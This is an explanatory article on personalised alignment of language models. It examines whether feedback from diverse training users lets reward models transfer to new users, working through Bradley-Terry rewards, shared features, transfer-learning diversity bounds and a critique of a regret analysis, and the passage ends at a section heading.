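# Does Training on Diverse Users Make Alignment Transfer to New Users?

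## What does it mean for alignment to transfer to a new user?

For large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, alignment means steering a model's behaviour towards a set of preferences or values. Developers do much of this by showing people two or more responses to the same prompt, recording which one each person prefers, and adjusting the model to produce more responses like the preferred ones. The people who supply this feedback are a tiny fraction of those who later use the model. Chatbots now have more than a billion users, but *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) reports that HH, a well-known open dataset of such feedback, holds 169,352 comparisons from just 115 people.

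A training user is a person whose feedback was used to train the model, and a new user is anyone else. Alignment transfers to a new user when the model behaves well by that person's standards.

Alignment transfers easily when the new user wants what nearly everyone wants, but transfer is hard for preferences that vary widely between people. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked 1,500 people how much various qualities matter in a language model. Factuality, fluency and helpfulness each averaged between 86 and 89 out of 100, with little spread. Reflecting the user's own values averaged 54, with answers across the whole scale.

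### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts from comparisons because people can pick the response they prefer even though they often cannot fully explain why, as Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) note in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*.

From these choices developers train a reward model, a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. The higher the number, the more the model expects people to like the response. The usual link between rewards and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is

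P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards. Suppose A has a reward of 2 and B a reward of 1. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a probability of about 73% that the person picks A. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal rewards give 50%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both responses changes nothing. Training works backwards from the recorded choices: an algorithm adjusts the reward model until it assigns those choices the highest probability it can.

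A reward model only scores text, so developers need a further step to change what the language model writes. The simplest is best-of-n sampling, in which the language model drafts several responses and the user receives the one with the highest reward. The other option is to retrain the language model. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) defines the target of this retraining as a model in which the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(η × reward), where η sets how strongly the reward affects the probabilities. If the original model produced A and B equally often, then with the rewards above, the retrained model produces A 73% of the time when η = 1 and 95% of the time when η = 3.

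### Why one reward must fail someone

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward to everyone's pooled choices. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with two responses to a subjective question, where 51% of people prefer the first and 49% prefer the second. Always giving the first response leaves 49% of users unhappy every time, while alternating in proportion to the votes leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

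Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 51% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.04. The gap is the same whether every user is nearly indifferent or 51% firmly prefer one option and 49% firmly prefer the other. A million more comparisons would make the estimate of this gap more precise but wouldn't help the 49%. If each user had a firm preference and the system could identify the user before choosing, it could satisfy all of them.

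Zhang and colleagues give an example with more at stake. A user writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that affirms their faith, and others want a secular one. Any single reward shared by all users must score one reply above the other or tie them, so it will misrepresent what some users prefer.

### Shared features and personal weights

The main alternative gives each user a separate reward without training a separate model for each. It assumes that people judge responses by the same features and differ in how much they value each one:

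reward for user u = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_Kφ_K

The φ terms are features of the response. Together they form the shared representation, which the model learns from all training users at once. The w terms are the user weights, which are specific to one person. A negative weight means the person dislikes that feature. K is the rank, the number of independent feature directions the representation can hold.

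We can score the replies in the grief example on two invented features, spiritual content and practical advice. The spiritual reply scores 1 on both, and the secular reply scores 0 on spiritual content and 2 on practical advice.

| | Weights (spiritual, practical) | Reward, spiritual reply | Reward, secular reply | Chance of preferring the spiritual reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religious user | 3, 1 | 4 | 2 | 88% |
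| Secular user | −1, 1 | 0 | 2 | 12% |
| One common reward for both | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 50% |

The two users agree about practical advice and disagree about faith. The common reward captures what they agree on, but it predicts their choices about faith no better than chance. The common weighting in the last row is an example of what researchers call a shared direction, the single weighting of features that best predicts the whole population's choices.

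In practice, nobody names the features in advance. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, start from an existing reward model that turns each response into 4,096 numbers. They learn between 1 and 20 directions in that space and fit each user's weights over them. They then split the weights into a part that everyone shares and each user's deviation from it. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, use the same basic form but require each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one. With a single feature, that rule makes it impossible to represent opposite tastes. Adding a second feature that is the negative of the first makes it possible again.

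The form assumes that a person's preferences can be expressed as a weighted sum of features learned from other people's choices. This holds more or less by construction for training users, since the algorithm chose the features to fit them. Whether it holds for new users is an open question.

### Meeting someone with no record

The system has no weights for a new user. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this cold-start problem as inferring preferences from minimal interaction when the system has no history for that user. Its example is a question about treating lower back pain. A physical therapist wants anatomical detail and clinical protocols, a patient wants plain guidance, and neither is likely to say so unprompted. The problem also arises with people the system knows well, whenever a task depends on preferences that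 their history doesn't cover.

*Agentic-Priors* (2026) applies the term only to the moment before the user has made any choice, while other work also includes the user's first few choices. The two situations call for different methods, so it helps to give them separate names.

In zero-shot transfer, the model has no feedback from the new user, so it has to treat them as a typical member of the population. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) suggests starting a new user at the average of all training users. In the grief example, that average is the last row of the table, which suits neither person.

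In few-shot adaptation, the new user makes a handful of comparisons, and the system uses these to estimate the user's weights, keeping the shared representation fixed. Barreto and colleagues point out that this small statistical problem reduces to logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. In their simulations, 30 comparisons were enough to fit a new user well. Eldagla and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 comparisons per person, while new users in one of the *LoRe* experiments supplied about four each.

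Because the features stay fixed, adaptation can give the newcomer any mixture of what the model already represents. It cannot add a feature.

### Three kinds of new user

That limit matters much more for some new users than for others. An in-population new user comes from the same population as the training users. If the training sample was large and varied, somebody in it probably had weights similar to the new user's.

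An out-of-population user belongs to a group or culture that the training population did not include. Such a user may still want a new mixture of familiar things. Suppose some training users wanted spiritual content and others wanted practical advice, but none wanted much of both, and a new user does. The population average is a poor first guess for this user because nobody in training had that combination of preferences. But the representation already includes both features, so a few comparisons can be enough to estimate how much weight the new user gives each.

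Transfer is hardest when a new user values something the training users' choices never revealed, either because none of them cared about it or because the responses they compared never differed in it. For example, a French speaker might care above all that the chatbot uses the formal *vous*, when no choice in the training data depended on formality. If two replies have the same spiritual content and practical advice but only one is formal, the reward gap between them is zero whatever weights the system tries, so the predicted preference is 50%. A hundred more comparisons from this user wouldn't change that. The system can predict this user's choices better only if formality happens to correlate with a feature the model does represent, and its predictions fail again on replies where that correlation doesn't hold.

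A person's nationality does not determine which case applies. Someone from a country missing from the data may still fit the known features, and a sample of a few hundred people from one country can easily miss a preference held by one in a thousand people there.

### What the usual tests cover

Most papers call all of these people "unseen users", and most test only the in-population kind. The reason lies partly in the available data.

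Kirk and colleagues' PRISM dataset links 1,500 participants born in 75 countries to 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants chose their own topics, though the researchers encouraged them to discuss values and controversial issues. They rated responses on a sliding scale, and researchers can convert these ratings into comparisons. All participants spoke English, and the sample skews White, Western and educated.

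Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment dataset contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median number of comparisons per person is 67, against 19 in PRISM. The same paper reports a separate opinion survey of 15,000 people in the same five countries, and Eldagla and colleagues mistakenly give that figure as the number of participants in Community Alignment.

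Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) simulated all the users in *PersonalLLM*. They took 10,402 prompts with eight responses each, scored every response with ten existing reward models, and defined each user as a random weighting of the ten scores. They can create any number of users this way, but they do not claim that these users closely resemble people. Because every new user is a weighting of the same ten scores, the simulation cannot produce a user who values something that none of those scores reflects.

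Researchers who work with real people usually split one pool of users into training and held-out groups. Bose, Xiong and colleagues split PRISM at random into 643 training users and 643 others, whom they describe as "completely new users with unseen preferences". These users are new to the model, but because the split is random, they come from the same population as the training users. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also splits its PRISM users into equal halves. Eldagla and colleagues fitted their model on 140 Community Alignment users and held out 60 from the same group. Barreto and colleagues held out 500 simulated users, whose likes and dislikes cover the same 13 features as those of the training users and occur with the same probabilities.

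The score in these tests is normally accuracy, the share of a new user's choices that the reward model predicts correctly. Random guessing would score 50%. High accuracy may only mean that the new user agrees with the majority. Eldagla and colleagues therefore compute accuracy twice, once with the person's own weights and once with the shared direction alone, and count only the difference as the benefit of personalisation. Accuracy also measures prediction rather than behaviour. Barreto and colleagues tested behaviour in simulation by letting the adapted reward model choose among up to 40 drafted responses.

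A few studies test new users whose preferences were absent from training, in simple settings. *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trained models on simulated users who preferred to talk about either cats or dogs, then tested them on users who preferred birds or rabbits. An earlier method, which stores each user as a list of 512 numbers, predicted the cat and dog users' preferences perfectly but was 45% accurate on the others, no better than guessing. Its accuracy on familiar preferences therefore did not predict its accuracy on new ones. The paper's own method, which writes a short summary of each user in plain words, was 94% accurate on the new users. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) runs a comparable test in two simulated control tasks, where the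 system gets 30 comparisons from a new user whose preferred behaviour was absent from training. The preferences in these tests are far simpler than the values that divide people in PRISM.

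## Why should varied training users help with a new one?

Few-shot adaptation can only recombine features the model already has, so it works when the training users' choices have produced the features a new user needs. Before anyone applied it to language models, researchers studied this problem as transfer learning, in which a model trained on several tasks has to learn another from very little data. The same mathematics applies to users if each task is predicting one person's choices.

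The central theorem, from *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020), is that features learned from many tasks help with a new one if the training tasks meet a formal diversity condition. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar condition to human feedback, assuming that users' weights span the whole space of possible weights. Kang calls a closely related condition "user diversity".

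### Learning in two stages

In the first stage, t training users each make n choices. An algorithm searches for the r features and the set of weights for each user that together best predict all n × t choices. The number r is the rank of the shared representation.

The second stage is few-shot adaptation: a new user makes m choices, and the algorithm fits only that user's r weights.

Each prediction starts from a list of d numbers that describes the two responses. A simple way to get this list is to subtract the numbers an existing reward model computes for response B from those it computes for response A. The logistic model in the theorem is then the Bradley-Terry model. In Eldagla and colleagues' setup, d is 4,096 and r is at most 20. Learning a person's preferences from scratch would mean estimating 4,096 numbers from that person's choices alone. With good shared features, only 20 or fewer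 need to be estimated.

However, the algorithm has access only to the choices, not to the features themselves, and a feature affects someone's choices only if that person gives it some weight.

### What counts as diverse

Tripuraneni and colleagues need a way to measure how far the learned features are from the true ones. They take a candidate set of features, give a user the best weights those features allow, and compute how much worse the predictions are than they would be with the true features and the user's true weights. This gap is the user's extra loss. They then define two distances:

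- The *task-averaged representation difference* is the average extra loss over the training users.
- The *worst-case representation difference* is the extra loss of whichever new user the candidate features serve worst, among all the new users that the system is meant to serve.

The first stage of learning pushes the average down, because it fits the features to the training users. A guarantee for every new user needs the worst case to be small. Diversity connects the two. The training users are (ν, ε)-diverse if, for every candidate set of features,

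worst-case difference ≤ (average difference) / ν + ε

Suppose ε is zero and the training users lose 0.01 each on average with some candidate features. If ν (the Greek letter nu) is 0.5, no new user can lose more than 0.02 with those features. If ν is 0.01, a new user could lose as much as 1. The term ε allows for an error that remains however well the features fit the training users. It is zero when every user's reward is a weighted sum of the features.

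For weighted sums, ν also has a concrete meaning, which comes from the second-moment matrix. This r-by-r table contains the product of every pair of a user's weights, averaged over all training users. Its eigenvalues measure how strongly the population's weights extend in each of r perpendicular directions.

To see why the smallest eigenvalue matters, suppose that the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that a candidate set misses one direction completely. A user's squared prediction error is then the square of their weight along that direction. The average of this error over the training users can be as low as the smallest eigenvalue, but the error is 1 for a new user whose weights have length one and point entirely in the missing direction. The ratio of the lowest average training error to this new user's error is therefore the smallest eigenvalue. Tripuraneni and colleagues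 prove that ν is at least a constant multiple of the smallest eigenvalue for yes-or-no choices too.

### What the bound means for a new user

When people make yes-or-no choices and their rewards are weighted sums, the theorem gives this bound, which holds with high probability:

extra loss for the new user ≤ (1/ν) × (√(dr²/(nt)) + √(r/n)) + √(r/m)

The formula leaves out constants and logarithms. Each part corresponds to a different source of error.

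| Part of the bound | Source of the error | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| √(dr²/(nt)) | Imprecise estimates of the shared features | More training choices in total |
| √(r/n) | Imprecise estimates of each training user's weights, which blur the features | More choices from each training user |
| 1/ν | Feature directions to which training users give little weight | More varied training users |
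| √(r/m) | Imprecise estimates of the new user's weights | More choices from the new user |

With unlimited data from diverse training users, only the √(r/m) term of the bound would remain. If the system had to learn a person's preferences from scratch, that term would be √(d/m) instead. With d = 4,096 and r = 10, that person would have to make about 410 times as many choices to get the same guarantee.

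The benefit applies to few-shot adaptation. The theorem requires m to be at least a constant multiple of r, and √(r/m) grows without limit as m approaches zero. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for zero-shot transfer, and it may not cover new users who supply only about four choices each, as in one of the *LoRe* experiments.

*Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2020) analyses numerical answers, such as ratings, instead of choices. When the features are linear functions of the d input numbers, its bound on the squared error is of order dr/(nt) + r/m, compared with d/m without shared features. This bound has no square roots, so doubling all the data halves it, while halving the bound for choices takes four times the data. The paper's diversity condition is demanding because it requires all r eigenvalues to be within a constant factor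 of one another, so that no direction is much weaker than the rest.

Du and colleagues also explain why a random sample of users is not enough by itself. Earlier work by Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2016) assumed only that tasks are drawn at random from some population. Their bound improves with more tasks but not with more data per task, and in some cases no better bound is possible. Du and colleagues get past this limit by making assumptions about how the training tasks cover the new one.

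Their main result is an average over new users whose weights favour no particular direction. For a specific new user, the bound can be up to r times larger. With ten features, the guarantee for a particular person can therefore be ten times weaker than the guarantee for the average new user.

### A feature that nobody values

Consider a population with three features: practical advice, spiritual content and formality. Of the training users, 90% have weights (1, 0.5, 0), so they value advice and also like spiritual content. The other 10% have weights (1, −0.5, 0), so they value advice just as much but dislike spiritual content. Nobody cares about formality. The second-moment matrix is:

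| | Advice | Spiritual content | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Advice** | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Spiritual content** | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
| **Formality** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The entry 0.4, for example, is 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.5. The eigenvalues are about 1.17, 0.077 and 0. Because the smallest is zero, 1/ν is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

More choices from the training users wouldn't help, because they all give formality a weight of zero. The probability of each choice is therefore the same whether the third feature is formality, the length of the reply or the number of commas, so all these candidates fit the training data equally well. Recruiting more people with the same two sets of weights would leave the matrix unchanged. A new user who values formality could still teach it to the system, but only if the system is allowed to learn new features and the user makes enough choices for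 it to learn formality from those choices alone.

Suppose 5% of the training users, taken proportionally from both groups, are replaced with people who value advice and formality equally, with weights (1, 0, 1). The eigenvalues become about 1.16, 0.089 and 0.039. The factor 1/ν falls from infinity to about 25, so the bound now shrinks as training data accumulates, provided the representation can encode all three features.

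| Share of training users with weights (1, 0, 1) | Smallest eigenvalue | 1/ν |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | infinite |
| 1% | 0.0097 | 103 |
| 5% | 0.039 | 25 |
| 20% | 0.050 | 20 |

The first few people who care about formality make the most difference. Raising their share from 5% to 20% improves the bound only slightly, because the weakest direction then depends mainly on spiritual content. Users' weights on spiritual content are small, and most people who like it also like advice, so their choices give less information about each preference separately.

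A factor of 25 is still large. If weights of the same average squared length were spread equally over all directions, each eigenvalue would be about 0.43 and 1/ν would be 2.3, which is 11 times smaller. Since the training terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n, each training user in the 5% population would have to make about 120 times as many choices to make up the difference. More varied users can therefore greatly reduce the amount of data needed, but if a direction is missing altogether, no amount of data from the same users can make up for it.

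### Do real users meet the assumptions?

The theorem assumes that all users, including the new one, face prompts and responses drawn from the same distribution. Users can see different prompts, but the prompts can't differ systematically from one person to another. Real conversations break this assumption. In PRISM, for example, people probably choose topics based on what they care about.

Later work shows that the assumption can be relaxed, and Du and colleagues already relax it in the linear case. There, the training users' inputs may differ from the new user's, as long as they vary in every direction in which the new user's inputs vary. The less they vary in those directions, the weaker the guarantee. For nonlinear features, however, they again assume a common pool of inputs.

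*Guarantees for Nonlinear Representation Learning* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) removes the restriction for nonlinear features too, again for squared error. In its analysis, 1/ν is the product of two numbers. One measures how well the training inputs cover the new user's inputs, and it equals 1 when everyone's inputs come from the same pool. The other measures how well the training users' weights cover the new user's weights. Both have to be finite, so the guarantee can fail if the training users only asked about programming and a new user asks about grief, even if all of them have identical tastes.

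Their measure of weight coverage is specific to one new user, whereas the smallest eigenvalue describes the worst possible case. In the example with 5% formality lovers, weight coverage is about 1.2 for a new user who resembles the majority, 10.5 for one who dislikes spiritual content, and 20 for one who resembles the formality group. Each figure here is one divided by the group's share of the training users. The same training set can therefore give a much stronger guarantee for one new user than for another.

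This also resolves an odd feature of the original example. When nobody valued formality, the smallest eigenvalue was zero and the bound gave no guarantee for anyone, even a new user with exactly the majority's tastes. Zhang, Lee and colleagues require only that the new user's weights be a combination of the training users' weights, which is true of a new user who is indifferent to formality but not of one who values it.

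**Each training user must make enough choices.** The theorem for choices requires n, the number of choices per training user, to exceed a constant multiple of d. With a description of 4,096 numbers, each user would have to make thousands of choices. The median user made 67 in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM. Even without this requirement, the bound would be too loose to use at that scale. With Community Alignment's 233,319 comparisons, d = 4,096 and r = 10, the two training terms add up to about 1.7 before the division by ν. Always predicting 50% gives a loss of only 0.69, so a bound of 1.7 doesn't guarantee better predictions than guessing. The theorem shows which quantities matter and how they trade off, but it can't predict a reward model's accuracy.

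Here too the later theory is closer to practice. Zhang, Lee and colleagues reduce the number of answers needed from each training user from about d to about r, plus a share of the answers needed to learn the features, which shrinks as users join. For linear features, the total is roughly r + rd/t, where t is the number of training users. With r = 10 and Community Alignment's 3,603 people, that is about 21 answers, ignoring constants and logarithms. The median participant supplied more than this, although the result covers numerical answers and not choices.

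They tested their predictions on simulated carts that have to keep a pole upright using camera images. Each cart needed its own controller, but all the controllers could share the part that locates the pole in the image. Learning that part from other carts helped when few demonstrations were available for the new cart. The benefit levelled off quickly once the new cart had more than ten demonstrations, the number each training cart had. This matches the theory, but the carts were designed to share features, and applying the result to human preferences assumes that they share features too.

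**True features within the model's reach.** Tripuraneni and colleagues assume that the family of features the algorithm searches includes the true ones. Park and colleagues assume the same for language models. In their setup, an existing model turns each response into a list of numbers, and some function in the chosen family must turn those numbers into the true features. If the numbers contain no information about some quality of the response, no function can recover it. This assumption is hard to check for human values because nobody observes the true features. Poor predictions for the training users could mean that the features are wrong, or only that people choose inconsistently.

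The guarantee also depends on the new user's reward being a weighted sum of the shared features. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) makes this explicit for sequential decisions by assuming that the new task's weights are a combination of the training tasks' weights and that the training data cover the new task's inputs. The paper notes that without those assumptions, there is no guarantee for a task with "totally unexplored functionalities".

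Users from outside the training population are more likely to violate this assumption than any of the others, as the simulated bird and rabbit lovers did in Nam and colleagues' experiment. New users from within the population are less likely to violate it, though the risk is higher if their tastes are rare.

Developers could try to measure diversity instead of assuming it. For a given set of learned features, Zhang, Lee and colleagues estimate ν by comparing how well those features fit the training tasks and the new task. They prove that the estimate converges to the right value when the answers contain no noise, but they expect it to be biased when there is noise, as there always is in human choices. The method also needs data from the new task, so developers can use it to check whether a training set covers a particular new user poorly, but not to guarantee in advance that the set will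 work for everyone.

### When tastes are not weighted sums

Some users' preferences don't fit the weighted sum of features used so far to represent every user's reward. For example, a lawyer may find a draft contract useless unless it gets nearly everything right, in which case a moderate improvement in any one feature doesn't make it more useful.

Xu and Tewari (2021), in *Representation Learning Beyond Linear Prediction Functions*, study tastes with this kind of threshold. In their example, each user scores a response zero unless its features almost exactly match that user's favourite combination. They prove that the number of training users needed for diversity grows exponentially with the number of features, roughly as 2^r for r features. Ten features can therefore require on the order of a thousand users, and twenty can require a million, whereas ten well-chosen users can cover ten features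 when tastes are weighted sums.

Each user's choices carry information only about responses close to that user's favourite, so a training user with a different favourite doesn't help with a new user. The number of clearly different favourites grows exponentially with the number of features. Xu and Tewari show that with too few training users, a set of features can fit every one of them perfectly and still fail for a new user. They prove a similar result when each user's own function includes the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve in the Bradley-Terry formula.

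They also give a more general lower bound based on the eluder dimension, a measure of how many examples it takes before outcomes elsewhere become predictable. With fewer training users than that, there can always be a new user whose error is at least t/2 times the average training user's error. In such a case, adding training users does not improve the guarantee for new users relative to the fit on the training users.

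One way to avoid these worst-case results is to restrict which new users the system has to serve. Tripuraneni and colleagues analyse a case with a single shared score, where users differ in how strongly they respond to each level of it. Features learned from the training users transfer to anyone whose response curve is within ε of a weighted average of the training users' curves. The drawback is that ν may be as low as 1/t.

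Another solution is to add features. Someone who likes formality in business letters but dislikes it in condolence messages has no fixed weight on formality. If the model has a separate formality feature for each setting, this taste becomes a weighted sum again. Xu and Tewari show that if r basis functions can closely approximate every user's function, r suitable training users are enough, up to the approximation error. But adding features raises the rank, so the training users have to cover more directions and there are more weights to estimate for each new user.

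The exponential result applies when the training users have complicated tastes. In the reverse case, Xu and Tewari find that features learned from users with simple, linear tastes can transfer to a new user with a more complicated reward function, such as a multi-layer neural network. The new user has to make more choices, because there is more to estimate.

They checked these predictions in simulations with neural networks, where each output of a training network represented one task. When they spread the same 4,000 observations over more outputs, the error on the new task fell and became less variable. When they made the training tasks nonlinear, features learned from those tasks gave no significant improvement over training on the new task alone, and the more complex versions did somewhat worse.

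## How much diversity is enough, and for whom?

A user wants the system to pick the response that suits them best, which it can do long before it predicts their choices accurately. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang analyzes how fast a system can learn to make these picks for a whole population, and concludes that a diverse population of users is both necessary and sufficient for the fastest rates.

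The proof that diversity is enough is sound, but the claim that diversity is required fails because the paper's other assumptions already guarantee its diversity condition, even for a population of identical users. They guarantee it because a feature that no training user values cannot make those users worse off and can harm only new users.

### Regret

Regret is the reward a user loses when the system's choice is worse than the best response available. In the grief example, the religious user's rewards were 4 for the spiritual reply and 2 for the secular one, so sending that user the secular reply costs 2. The secular user's rewards were 0 and 2, so the spiritual reply costs that user 2. If the two users write equally often and the system always sends the spiritual reply, the average regret is 1 per round. In general,

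regret = average over users and prompts of [reward of the user's best response − reward of the response the model ranks first]

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, calls this temperature-zero regret, because a language model at temperature zero always gives its top option. A stricter measure, KL-regularised regret, also counts errors in how often a randomising model produces each response. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1 and the model estimates it as 1.5. If η = 1 and the original model produced both responses equally often, the retrained model should produce the better one 73% of the time but produces it 82% of the time. Its KL-regularised regret is positive, but its temperature-zero regret is zero because it ranks the better response first.

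Wu and colleagues proved in 2025 that total KL-regularised regret over T rounds grows no faster than log T. Kang proved that, for a single reward shared by everyone, total temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit however long the system runs. In a simulation with six possible responses, regret per round fell almost to zero well before round 100. The personalised paper uses these rates as its benchmark and examines when a system can match them if every user has different weights.

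### The diversity condition

In each round, a random training user arrives with a prompt, the current model generates two or more responses, and the user picks one. The learner then refits the shared features and everyone's weights to all the choices so far and retrains the language model on the new rewards. Kang calls this learner greedy because it never chooses responses just to gain information. It doesn't need to, because the retrained model can still produce every response the original model could.

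The analysis rests on two assumptions about the set of candidate models that the learner chooses from, which includes the true one:

- **Compactness.** The set is closed and bounded, and rewards change continuously with a model's parameters.
- **Uniform gap.** In every candidate model, each user's best response to each prompt beats the runner-up by at least a fixed amount Δ.

Now suppose that p is the true model and q is another candidate. They give every user almost the same weights but use different features, and q's mistakes cost users at least ε on average. The learner needs some way to tell q from p, and its only evidence is the training users' choices. Write g for the difference between the two models' features for a given response, and G for the second-moment matrix of the users' weights. The visibility of the difference is then

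average over prompts and responses of gᵀGg

This expression equals the average of (wᵢ · g)² over the training users, where wᵢ is user i's weights. It is the mean squared change in those users' rewards when q's features replace p's. Kang's condition, *decision-relevant user diversity*, is that this average stays above some fixed positive number for all such pairs, however closely their weights match.

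A simpler sufficient condition is that G has full rank, meaning none of its eigenvalues is zero. Any change to the features then affects somebody's rewards.

The three-feature population from the previous section, in which nobody valued formality, fails the full-rank test. If p's third feature is formality and q's is the number of commas, gᵀGg is zero because every training user gives the third feature a weight of zero. Yet this pair doesn't violate decision-relevant diversity. The condition only concerns pairs in which q causes regret, and here q causes none because the two models rank responses identically for every training user.

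### What the theorems promise

| | With diversity | Without diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret over T rounds of online learning | Below a fixed ceiling | At least a constant times log T |
| Comparisons needed for an average regret of ε in a fixed dataset | Order log(1/ε) | Order log(1/ε), because the theorem doesn't assume diversity |

Even the bad case in the first row is mild, because log T only doubles as the number of rounds grows from a thousand to a million. The second row makes no assumption about diversity, which is the first sign that something is wrong with the necessity claim.

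The proof of the fixed ceiling has four steps. The gap and compactness assumptions imply that the candidates produce only finitely many sets of best responses, so a model's regret is either zero or at least some minimum. Diversity ensures that any model with positive regret predicts the training users' choices measurably worse than the true model does. Because the language model keeps sampling a range of responses, this difference shows up in the data. The probability that the learner still prefers a bad model therefore falls exponentially with the number of rounds, and exponentially shrinking losses have a finite sum.

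For a fixed dataset, the same exponential decline gives the log(1/ε) rate. Kang also proves that no learner can improve on this rate if two candidate models differ on someone's best response.

However, the ceiling may be very high. Suppose pairs of responses have rewards between −1 and 1, η = 1, and every model with positive regret has an average prediction loss at least 0.1 higher than the true model's. The formula then gives a ceiling of more than 400 million times the largest loss a single response can cause. With a fixed dataset, each tenfold reduction in ε takes about 214,000 more comparisons. Like the transfer bounds, these formulas are too loose to predict how a real system performs.

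The uniform gap is also a stronger assumption than it looks. In the grief example, suppose a user's weight on practical advice is 1. If the weight on spiritual content moves from 3 to −1, it passes through 1, where the two replies tie, so the set of candidates must exclude weights at and near that point. If the candidates formed one connected range with no ties, they would all agree on every best response, leaving nothing to learn. Kang acknowledges that the single-reward simulation breaks this assumption, because its learner can choose a model that scores all responses equally.

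### The simulation

To test the personalised theorem, Kang simulated ten users whose rewards depend on ten hidden features. Each user had 100 prompts with 100 candidate responses per prompt, making 100,000 cases across all users. The learner ran once at each of three values of η, for 400,000 rounds per run.

| η | Total regret after 200,000 rounds | Total regret after 400,000 rounds | Last round with any regret |
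|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Nearly all the regret came early, as the theorem predicts. When η = 1, a few mistakes occurred very late, in a part of the run that the published graph cuts off.

The users passed the full-rank test for diversity, with a smallest eigenvalue of 3.05. Kang also reports a separate diversity score of 17.46, which combines the variation in users' weights with the features that distinguish the top two responses in the hardest cases. That score can't rule out a missing direction, because it is a sum over directions and can be high even if one of them contributes nothing. It also measures variation around the users' average weights, and ten users can vary around their average in at most nine directions, one fewer than the number of features.

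A second set of simulations used fixed datasets of up to 100,000 comparisons from 10, 50 or 100 users. The smallest eigenvalue rose from 0.12 with 10 users to 13 with 50 and 23 with 100, and regret fell roughly exponentially in all three cases. No simulation in the paper removes diversity, so they test only whether diversity is sufficient. One could test whether it is necessary by giving every user a weight of zero on one feature and checking whether total regret keeps growing.

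### Why the condition cannot fail

There is good reason to expect that it wouldn't. Suppose p and q give each user the same weights, and gᵀGg is zero. Then replacing p with q doesn't change any training user's reward for any response. For each of these users, both models rank the same response first, so q causes no regret. The condition only covers pairs with a regret of at least ε, so a pair like this can't violate it.

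Compactness rules out failure in the limit, which would require a sequence of pairs whose differences become ever harder to see while the regret stays at ε or above. Some of the pairs in any such sequence would approach a limiting pair that is also in the candidate set. In that limiting pair, the weights match and the difference is invisible, so the regret is zero. But the uniform gap prevents best responses from flipping when rewards change very slightly, so regret can't drop from ε or above to zero in the limit, and no such sequence exists.

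Kang's appendix comes very close to this argument. Its proof that full rank is sufficient uses full rank to show that the two models' features converge, and then that the users' rewards converge as a result. But the rewards converge as soon as gᵀGg shrinks to zero and the weights match, so the proof works without assuming full rank. The appendix also proves, from compactness and the gap alone, that every model with positive regret predicts choices measurably worse than the true one. Another theorem in the appendix shows that this property is equivalent to decision-relevant diversity, so this diversity always holds under the paper's assumptions.

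The single-reward theorem provides an independent check. If a system ignores the shared features and trains a separate reward model for each of the ten users, the theorem caps each user's total regret, and therefore their sum. The log T result is supposed to apply to every learner in a broad class that includes this one, so this cap means the failure case can't arise. Sharing features may speed up learning, but each training user eventually makes enough choices for the system to learn that person's preferences from those choices alone.

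The log T theorem is therefore valid, but no population satisfies its premise. The fixed-ceiling theorem becomes stronger, since it applies to any finite population of training users.

One part of the necessity argument does survive. For two particular models, Kang proves a lower bound on the total regret that any learner in this class must suffer under at least one of them. Adding up its terms over a long run gives roughly

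total regret ≥ (2/3) × Δ × s³ / κ

where s is the share of cases in which the models choose different responses, and κ measures how visible their difference is in users' choices. If they disagree in half of all cases and Δ is 1, the minimum is about 8 when κ is 0.01 and about 830 when κ is 0.0001. The regret is finite for any given pair, but it can be very large.

More varied users wouldn't necessarily reduce it. When two models disagree about a user's best response, the gap assumption means that their estimates of the reward difference between the two disputed responses differ by at least 2Δ, so that user's choices between the two would reveal the disagreement. For a given s, κ can therefore be tiny only if the original model rarely drafts the disputed responses. In that case, the system needs to show people more varied responses.

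The necessity claim would still fail without the gap assumption. Consider one user who cares about one feature, with a weight of either +w or −w. When w is small, it takes on the order of 1/w² comparisons to learn the sign, and each mistake adds regret proportional to w. Total regret is therefore on the order of 1/w, which grows without bound as w approaches zero. Near-ties cause this growth, however diverse the other users are.

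### When each person gives little feedback

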